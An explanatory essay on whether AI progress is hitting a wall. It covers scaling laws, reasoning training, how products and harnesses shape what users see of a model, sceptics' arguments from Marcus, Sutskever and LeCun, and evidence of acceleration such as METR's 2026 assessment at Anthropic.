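# Whether AI progress is hitting a wall, and how interfaces change what people see of it

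## What counts as a slowdown, and what separates a model from a product

AI companies release new language models several times a year, and people have argued since 2022 about whether each generation still improves on the last by as much as before. Critics have repeatedly said that progress in frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, is slowing or has hit a wall, while most measures of what the models can do have kept rising. People also disagree about how products affect the perception of progress. Some say that new features and interfaces are mistaken for progress in the models, and others say that poor interfaces hide progress the models have made.

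In November 2026, new evidence appeared both for and against the view that AI progress is hitting a wall. On the 10th, the panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which assesses the field every five years, published its third report. Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report* that the panel found that scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more computing and data, is running short of new high-quality data, and that computing for frontier models costs too much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated five days earlier, shows the best score on its combined index of capabilities rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without the newer reasoning training. Both findings can be true, because the panel was describing what progress needs and costs, while Epoch was measuring how much progress occurs each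 year.

### Three meanings of "wall"

A wall can mean a ceiling, a level of capability that a model can't exceed just by adding more of the same input. It can mean falling returns, where each extra unit of computing, data or money produces less improvement than the one before. Or it can mean a slower pace, with less improvement per year.

A model that nears a ceiling will show falling returns and, eventually, a slower pace of progress, but neither proves that a ceiling is near. Returns can fall for decades with no ceiling in sight, and the pace can hold steady during that time if developers increase the inputs fast enough. The pace can also drop because money runs short, even if returns haven't changed.

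Progress can continue while returns diminish, but people often treat diminishing returns as a halt. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, told TIME that the reports of diminishing returns in late 2024 suggested the field had finally "hit a wall", and added, "Now it seems like we are stuck." A commenter quoted on Econlib argues instead that returns in AI have diminished "right from the start" and that the questions worth asking are how much and why. Marcus made a better point in the same interview when he said that new systems were falling short of what the industry's own formulas predicted. That would be a change in the returns themselves, and judging it requires knowing what the formulas are and which part of building a model they describe.

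### How developers build a model

Building a model starts with pretraining. The developer takes a very large collection of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the average penalty for wrong guesses. Some researchers prefer to report perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss.

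In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of its internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. He treats pretraining as the step that creates a model's abilities, and everything afterwards as ways of drawing them out.

Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best on checkable tasks, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass its tests, because software can score millions of attempts.

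Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could already make good use of such steps, and the company then deliberately trained for that ability. Writing the steps takes more inference compute, which is the computing a model uses when it answers rather than when it is trained. Ord (2025) argues in *How well does RL scale?* that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models use longer chains of thought productively, and that it improves answers of a fixed length only a little. If he is right, developers now pay for a good part of progress each time a model answers, rather than once during training.

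The stages can improve at very different speeds. Pachocki notes that reasoning drastically raises a model's capability without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's chart. He concludes that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, and that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. The chart's exact shape should be read with some caution because it rests on a small amount of test data. But the International AI Safety Report, as described in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found a similar shift across the field, with improvement increasingly coming from work after pretraining. Someone who watched only pretraining in those years could have reported a stall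 while the models were still improving.

### Scaling laws, and an example with a calendar in it

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size and to the data and computing used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law, meaning that each time an input is multiplied by a fixed factor, the loss shrinks by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The curve showed no bend at the top of the tested range, though the paper noted that it had to flatten before reaching zero. The paper also found that returns drop off if a developer enlarges only the model or only the data, which is why a shortage of fresh text worries people.

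Later researchers put the flattening into the formula:

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C the compute, A a constant and α the exponent. E is a floor, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies with the entropy of natural text. Even a perfect predictor would sometimes guess wrong, because a writer can continue a sentence in more than one way. Any loss above E is reducible error. For this measure, E sets the ceiling on capability and α determines the returns to added compute. The formula doesn't include time, so the yearly pace depends on how fast C grows, which depends on investors and chip factories.

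If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the reducible error, and halving that error would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. A factor that large is plausible. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reports the same factor for total loss, where going from 6 to 3 took a millionfold increase in compute.

Those returns are very poor, but if compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has for frontier language models since 2020, the error still falls by about 8% a year and halves in under nine years. If growth drops to twofold, the error falls by about 3% a year and takes twenty years to halve. Someone who saw only the yearly figures would see progress slow by more than half and might well blame the models, even though α had not changed.

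Such a drop is possible. The leading laboratories have been expanding their computing faster than the world's supply of AI computing has grown, and Epoch AI expects that once they hold a much larger share of that supply, their growth will depend more on total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs have also been getting longer, and Epoch AI estimates that around 2027 they will reach about nine months, the longest useful length.

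*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents. Nearly all the studies that fit total loss, with no floor in the formula, find an exponent of about 0.05. Studies that allow for a floor mostly find larger exponents for the reducible part of the loss: 0.065 to 0.074 in that paper's own runs, depending on how one counts compute; about 0.12 for GPT-4, from points read off a published figure; and 0.154 for Chinchilla, a 2022 study of more than 400 models.

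Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed 240 of the Chinchilla results from a plot. They found that the original fit had stopped too early, and corrected it to:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When a developer splits a compute budget well between the two, the exponent on compute is the product of these exponents divided by their sum, or about 0.18. So the illustration is too gloomy about reducible error, as some arithmetic on the fitted exponents shows:

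| Exponent on reducible error | Error removed by 10× compute | Compute needed to halve the error | Yearly fall if compute grows 5× | Yearly fall if compute grows 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (illustration) | 11% | about 1,000,000× | 8% | 3% |
| 0.154 (Chinchilla, original fit) | 30% | about 90× | 22% | 10% |
| 0.18 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 34% | about 50× | 25% | 12% |

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, do not accept that reducible error is the right measure. They reserve the word "wall" for a negative exponent, where more data makes predictions worse, and they agree that nobody has hit one. They object to the low returns, because at an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources, which they call unsustainable. They argue that including a floor does not help, because in a large model the floor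 makes up so much of the loss that the effective exponent still falls to between 0.05 and 0.10.

The mathematics is correct, but the measure of returns includes loss that no model can eliminate. Under the corrected formula, the Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. No amount of compute could halve the total, because even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.82. The exponent on the reducible part seems more useful to a developer who wants to know how much the next tenfold increase in compute would improve a model.

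Nobody knows where the floor is. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, the fitted floor for a single set of runs rose from 0.01 to 1.05 as the researchers relaxed the limit they had set on it, and the exponent rose from 0.048 to 0.074. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving the floor out changes the exponent for one family of models by nearly a factor of two. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* also finds that a formula with two power terms fits its runs better than a formula with one, and that the term governing the larger runs has an exponent of only about 0.03. But GPT-3, from 2020, used over 200 times as much compute as the largest of those runs, so it would be rash to apply that exponent to frontier models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats all such laws as local fits to data, with slopes that differ between regimes, and it seems reasonable to trust them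 only that far.

### From prediction error to ability

People buy a model for what it can do, not for its loss. Loss fell only about 8% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale, and OpenAI did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, ever smaller improvements in prediction will accompany larger gains in intelligence. The formulas above neither support nor contradict this forecast.

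People who track progress mostly test what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for each model, estimated from results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation group METR generally charts time horizons at success rates of 50% or 80%, as Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. According to OpenAI, the tests from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 years were largely saturated by GPT-4. Scores on a saturated test stay flat even if models keep improving, so a careless reader can mistake a limit of the test for a limit of the models.

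### One request through a product

Few people ever deal with a model directly. Suppose an accountant uploads a bank statement and a folder of invoices to a chat assistant and asks why the totals disagree. (The case is invented, and products differ in how they arrange the steps.)

She sees the interface, which includes a text box, an upload button, and perhaps a voice mode or a document editor. Behind it, the product checks her account. Her price tier determines which models she can use, how often, and how much computing each request may use. If the product has a router, that software then picks a model for her request or decides how much reasoning the request gets. Her question looks easy, so it may go to a small, cheap model.

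The model only receives and produces text, so it cannot open her files by itself. The harness connects it to everything else. The harness sends the model the company's standing instructions, her question, any stored notes about her and a list of available tools. The model writes a command to read the bank statement, and the harness runs the command and returns the contents. The model then writes a command to read the first invoice. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. The interface then displays the answer, often without the steps that led to it.

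If the answer is wrong, the router may have picked a weak model. The harness may have cut the bank statement off after two hundred rows, or the interface may have hidden a warning that three invoices were unreadable. The model may also be unable to do the job. She has learned something about the limits of AI only in that last case, and only if her tier gave her a frontier model.

If the company raises the row limit next month, she will get the right answer and the assistant will seem smarter, even though the model is the same. If the company switches to a much stronger model but she only asks for help with polite emails, she may see no difference. Test scores are ambiguous in the same way, since a benchmark for agents measures the model together with the harness it runs in. Reasoning is hard to assign to either the model or the product, because the model learns the skill in training but the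 product sets how long it can think.

The strongest model may not be in any product. METR studied how much Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was speeding up its own research with AI. It reported in November 2026, with wide uncertainty, that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule that out, but people who use AI through a product such as accounting software will not be using those models.

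## The case that progress is slowing

Today's language models are built with deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples. Years before ChatGPT, Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* (2018) that this method "may well be approaching a wall", much as he had anticipated in 2012. Many others have joined him since, but the claim has changed. In 2022 it was that bigger models were ceasing to get better at things like reasoning. Sceptics now mostly accept that models have got better at reasoning in tests, but doubt how far the improvement extends beyond tests.

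### Marcus's essay of 2022

Marcus made his case in a 2022 essay in Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He and the computer scientist Ernie Davis had tested GPT-3, then the best-known language model, on everyday situations. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus concluded that the model was fluent but could not reason about the most basic facts of daily life.

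He had two objections to scaling. The scaling laws measure how well a network predicts words, and he argued that predicting words better does not amount to understanding them. He also thought the laws were only observed patterns that might stop holding, as Moore's law of chip progress arguably had. He cited work from DeepMind and others on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He suggested that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

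Marcus wanted to bring back symbol manipulation and combine it with neural networks. A program that manipulates symbols applies a rule to whatever value a variable holds, so the rule x = y + 2 works even for values of y the program has never processed. A neural network relies on similarity to its training examples, so Marcus expected it to do badly on inputs unlike any of them. As evidence, he cited a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1.

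OpenAI released GPT-4 a year and four days after Marcus's essay. In the company's own tests, it scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, against 85.5% for GPT-3.5. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter objected that GPT-4 was a significant advance over GPT-3. Marcus had partly anticipated this objection in 2022, after the essay came out. He granted then that bigger models kept doing more impressive things, "So far", but argued against the idea that scale alone would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities. He has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI.

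That is a fair description of most of the essay, and people still dispute the larger claim. But Marcus had also said that scale was faltering at reasoning and common sense, and models improved at both within about a year, largely because of a bigger training run, the approach he had doubted.

### The reports of November 2024

The next round of scepticism was better supported, because its evidence came from inside the AI companies. In November 2024, several news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen smaller gains than they expected from their newest, larger models. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, all three were moving their focus from pretraining to techniques such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and multi-step inference.

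Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said that everyone was now looking for the next thing. This was striking because, as Forethought notes, he is one of the people who credit the scaling laws with leading them to the current way of building AI. He also had a reason to hope he was right, since his company had far less money than its rivals and would gain if the next advance depended less on spending.

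A month later, at the NeurIPS research conference, Sutskever attributed the plateau to limited training data, since computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, had scored about 5%. The people interviewed in PYMNTS's *AI Progress Shifts Beyond Raw Data and Computing Power* thought that performance was still advancing, but that this was due to new techniques as well as larger inputs. One said that for this new kind of scaling "the sky seems to be the limit".

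The reports now look right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI, whose loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But people drew the wrong conclusion from the reports. Marcus thought the field was stuck, and within weeks the best models could solve problems that earlier models could not.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model without reasoning training. Many people found it disappointing, and for some it confirmed the previous autumn's reports. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

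GPT-5 followed in August, after more than two years of anticipation. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Some complaints were about the product, since the new router broke down on launch day and people got weaker answers than the model could give. But many people who had used GPT-5 at its best also thought it was a modest improvement on the models just before it. They had expected something like the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

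GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling because OpenAI used less compute to pretrain it than it had for GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. According to Transformer, continuing that trend would have taken 10^27 arithmetic operations in pretraining, enough to repeat GPT-2's whole training run a million times.

A sceptic can answer that OpenAI's decision not to build a bigger model was itself the evidence of a slowdown. OpenAI had the money and the motive to build one, and would have done so if it had expected a bigger model to be better. This is partly right, but a developer with a limited number of chips will use them where they produce the most improvement, and in 2025 that was reinforcement learning. The choice suggests that returns on pretraining were lower than returns on reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether they were low in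 absolute terms. If thezvi reads OpenAI's loss chart correctly, pretraining was improving again within a year of GPT-5's release. Epoch AI's index of capabilities also kept rising throughout the period of disappointment.

### The 2026 version

By 2026 it was hard to argue that test scores were flat. In its *2026 AI Index Report*, published that April, Stanford HAI found that capability was not plateauing. It also collected many failures, which R&D World put beside the successes in *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. For instance, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best models misread about half of the clock faces they were shown.

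| Test | Task | Best AI result | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 93% | 81.2% (experts) |
| PaperArena | Research questions based on scientific papers | 38.8% | 83.5% (PhD experts) |
| ClockBench | Reading analogue clocks | 50.1% | 90.1% |

People call this pattern a "jagged frontier". Sceptics see it as a sign that models get good at what developers train and test them on, and that these skills carry over to other tasks less than they would in a person. For example, a person who can answer graduate science questions can usually tell the time. Naam makes a related argument using tests based on real research work.

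In February 2026, a prompt spread online that asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The company Opper put the question once to each of 53 models, and 42 got it wrong. Yubo Li and colleagues then studied six open models and found that the short distance had between 8.7 and 38 times as much influence on the answer as the purpose of the trip. Their finding is more informative than the anecdote because it identifies the shortcut the models were taking. IBM's Think site, however, argued that ambiguity in the question was part of the problem.

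Some viral failures are better evidence of slowing progress than others. When a TikTok creator asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run and stopped it after a few seconds, it told him he had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. The missing timer was a product fault that OpenAI could fix without improving the model, but the confident false answer was a fault in the model.

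Earlier versions of this argument had about a year to be proved right or wrong, and this one has not had that long yet. It is also harder to refute than the 2022 version, because models will presumably always fail at something odd. Many of the failures in the AI Index come from 2025 models, and newer models may already avoid some of them. The comparison with PhD experts on PaperArena seems to be stronger evidence than the clock or car wash examples, because it involves work that people want done. If the best models caught up with the experts there without special training for it, the sceptics would have to concede part of their argument.

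### Whether each rescue confirms the diagnosis

Sceptics can reasonably answer this record by saying that pretraining really was stalling in 2024, and that progress continued only because developers found a different technique, reasoning training. They can take the need for that technique as evidence that they were right about pretraining.

In July 2025, Marcus also argued that o3 had vindicated his hybrid approach, because it could write and run Python code, and a Python interpreter manipulates symbols in the way he had recommended. He told Communications of the ACM that language models resemble the fast, reflexive system of thought described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, while classical AI resembles the slow, deliberate one. He thinks combining them would help but would not be enough.

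The reply fits November 2024 well, because pretraining at OpenAI had stalled and reasoning training did raise what the models could do. It doesn't fit 2022, when the next big advance came largely from more of the same. It only partly fits GPT-5, because the supposedly exhausted technique started working again afterwards. Marcus's claim to vindication is partly fair, since models do get better answers when they can run code. But a neural network trained at great scale determines what code to write, and in 2022 he had doubted that such networks could reason about a glass of juice.

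The reply also concedes that AI progress continued, since it says reasoning training rescued that progress. Of the three things people mean by a wall, this defence keeps the claim that returns to one input are falling, but gives up the prediction that progress will slow. Marcus himself makes a comparison with Moore's law. Chipmakers kept fitting more transistors onto a chip for decades by switching methods when an old one ran out. A critic who correctly identified every exhausted method would still have been wrong, for most of that time, about how fast chips would improve.

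OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, two months before the reports of weak returns. When people concluded in November that the field was stuck, they could already use the technique that would lead to further progress.

Still, the reply shows that steady progress has depended on researchers finding a new technique when an old one weakened. Optimists tend to overlook this, but a forecast that extends the trend assumes that researchers will keep finding new techniques. For language models, the clear case of a new technique taking over from a stalled one is reasoning training, and one success is weak evidence that the pattern will continue. Reasoning training may also have limits, and Ord's argument that it works mainly by paying for longer answers suggests that cost could be one of them.

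### Running out of text

Sceptics now rely on four main arguments, and only the first is directly about the pace of progress.

The 2022 Chinchilla study found that a developer should double the training data for every fourfold increase in compute. A training run with a hundred times the compute, the usual step between early GPT generations, therefore needs ten times as much text, and the step after that needs a hundred times as much as the first run. People do not write that much new text in the two or three years between generations.

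Developers hoped to fill the gap with synthetic data, which is text written by models. Stanford HAI found that synthetic data was still not replacing real data in pretraining. It also found that the reported sizes of the largest models had stayed near a trillion parameters for three years, although training compute kept rising. The finding about size is weak evidence because the leading companies have stopped publishing the sizes of their models.

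A shortage of text would lower the returns on pretraining without necessarily slowing progress overall. Reinforcement learning depends much less on what people have written, because the model learns from its own attempts. But it works best on tasks whose results can be checked, so developers who run short of text will train more on mathematics and programming. The next argument is about how much that training helps with other tasks.

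### Weak generalisation

Sutskever returned to the subject in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, until he has memorised every technique and can solve nearly any contest problem. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because his ability did not come from drilling. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so. Developers create training tasks that look like the tests they want models to pass, and the models then pass the tests but make elementary mistakes in real work.

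The analogy explains the jagged results quite well, but it is less clear that it predicts a slowdown. A student who can practise every subject for 10,000 hours might not need to generalise much, and AI companies can afford to train models on a great many subjects. The argument is strongest for skills that are hard to practise because nobody can score a million attempts at them, such as managing a project over months or judging which research question is worth asking.

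A few days after the interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling current methods would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. This is a much weaker claim than the plateau reported a year earlier, and it is probably the most careful statement of the sceptical view by anyone prominent. It allows for any amount of further progress on benchmarks, so rising scores are not evidence against it.

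### No learning after deployment

A finished model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. An assistant that misreads a supplier's invoices in January will still misread them in June, unless someone corrects it each time or the software around the model saves a note and includes it in later prompts.

In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave this as his main reason for doubting that AGI was near. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a student who must leave the room at the first mistake. The teacher then writes down what went wrong, and the next student tries to play well from the notes alone. No notes would be enough, because people learn an instrument by playing, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel thought using language models at work was similar. A human employee is not very useful on the first day, and becomes valuable by building up context and learning from small failures,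 which the models could not do.

Written notes work better for bookkeeping than for learning the saxophone. Models can now read very long instructions, and developers release retrained versions several times a year, so some lessons from use reach the next version. These are at best partial substitutes for learning on the job, because the retrained model does not learn the habits of one particular office.

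Models' inability to learn after deployment can't explain why progress would slow now. GPT-3 had the same limitation, and models have improved enormously since then without overcoming it. It may still limit how useful they can become.

### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. He objects to language models as a route to human-level intelligence but, unlike Marcus, does not object to neural networks. In late 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to start a company based on an alternative approach.

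One of his arguments is mathematical. Suppose that each token a model writes has an independent chance e of taking the answer somewhere from which it cannot recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still good at the end is then:

P = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance that any given token makes the answer wrong, is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. LeCun concluded that long answers were bound to go wrong.

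The argument wrongly assumes that errors are independent and final. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and they often correct earlier mistakes along the way. If the formula described them, longer reasoning would make their answers worse, but the gains of o1 and o3 came from longer reasoning. The argument was reasonable for the models of early 2023 but has not held up since.

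LeCun's other argument, which has held up better, is that most of what people know about the world does not come from language. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through sight alone as there is in the text used to train the largest language models. The child has learned from this data how objects fall, break and block each other. Text describes these things incompletely because writers assume readers already know them.

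LeCun would train a system on video instead. It couldn't predict every pixel of the next frame, because the exact movement of each leaf on a tree is unpredictable. In his design, one network turns each part of a scene into a compact description, and another predicts the description of a missing part from the descriptions of the other parts. The descriptions can omit the leaves but include an approaching car. The system could then plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the best one.

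If LeCun is right, language models have a ceiling, but it could be far above their current abilities in fields where people work in writing, such as law, mathematics and programming. Developers also train their leading models on images and other material besides text, which somewhat weakens the contrast with the child. His case would be much stronger if a system he designed did something useful that language models cannot.

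### The AI100 panel

The AI100 study of November 2026 is the most authoritative support so far for the argument about scaling. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel, whose members include Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. Constantin's headline was that scaling is "running out of road". Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, gives the panel's own milder summary, which is that the limits on data and compute are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

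So the panel describes a change of method, much as the sceptics' defence of 2024 does. It supports their claim that returns to the old approach are falling, but not their claim about pace, since its twelfth conclusion is that the speed of development over the past five years has been unprecedented. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

The panel's finding on investment may matter more for the sceptics' case. It wrote that investment in data centres and chips had outgrown earlier booms, while the economic effect of AI did not yet appear in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. "AI is not yet paying its way," it concluded. If investors lose patience before that changes, progress could slow for lack of compute. The panel allowed for this in its forecast, expecting the next five years to be as surprising as the last five "if the current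 pace is sustained".

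## The case that progress is steady or speeding up

Some people who think AI progress is not slowing say the pace has held steady, with models improving about as much each year as they did the year before. Others say the pace has increased. A steady pace would be enough to rule out a slowdown, but acceleration would matter more because it may come from AI helping to build better AI, which could then help even more.

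Most people on both sides accept that progress sped up around the start of 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the length of tasks models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. The current dispute is over whether a second acceleration began in late 2025. The best evidence for a steady pace is Epoch AI's index, in which the faster trend starts in early 2024. METR, Anthropic and thezvi think the pace has risen again, at least at Anthropic.

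The dispute grew when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the evidence that spring. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two, while estimates on Epoch AI's scale put it on the existing trend. Todd wondered which index to trust, but a commenter pointed out that both results came from Anthropic's data. Ramez Naam had converted the company's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was a big jump for Anthropic but roughly in line with the industry's trend.

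Mythos caused the most alarm over its hacking-related skills, but Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* notes that the model's score on one Microsoft cybersecurity benchmark was almost exactly what the trend in earlier models predicted.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then got a much closer look at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

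The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends a good deal on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

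METR concluded from these numbers and its other evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. The team disagreed, but most people on the project came to hold this view, and according to thezvi they had not expected to find much acceleration. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about messier work.

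METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic had said that the gains it could identify in Mythos came from human research.

The company's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing what to work on.

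METR also looked for anything that might soon stop progress, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing over the next 12 months. This conflicts with the AI100 panel's worries about data. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it says it is not confident in its current one. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this view, as thezvi points out.

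### What staff surveys can explain

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the average estimate was about half that.

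Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for related reasons, including its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In METR's past research, software engineers had greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them.

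Even with an accurate survey, it would be hard to convert a speedup in engineering into a speedup in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, researchers also need compute to run experiments, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

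Todd uses nearly the same conversion, with a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity producing 1.2 times the progress. If the same proportional relationship held for larger gains, doubling overall progress would require people to be about six times as productive, and Anthropic's staff now report a twelvefold gain. But in the spring, when its staff were reporting a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly a fortyfold gain, so even a true twelvefold gain would be too small. The surveys therefore can't establish AI's share of the acceleration, and METR's guess of 80% has to rest on other evidence.

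### Trusting a redacted report

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information under their agreement. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His argument is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's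 judgement more than METR says is ideal.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a reason to want investors to think it was improving quickly. It also had a reason to want a low number, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a "dramatic acceleration". In its August public risk report, the company described AI's effect on its research as significant but still short of a doubling.

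*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a remark that the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied 1.97. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR reached a higher figure than the company's public one, so it is probably not just repeating what the company wants to hear.

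### Rising inputs

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano object that inputs are rising. A company that hires more researchers and buys more chips may well make faster progress even if its AI systems contribute nothing to the research.

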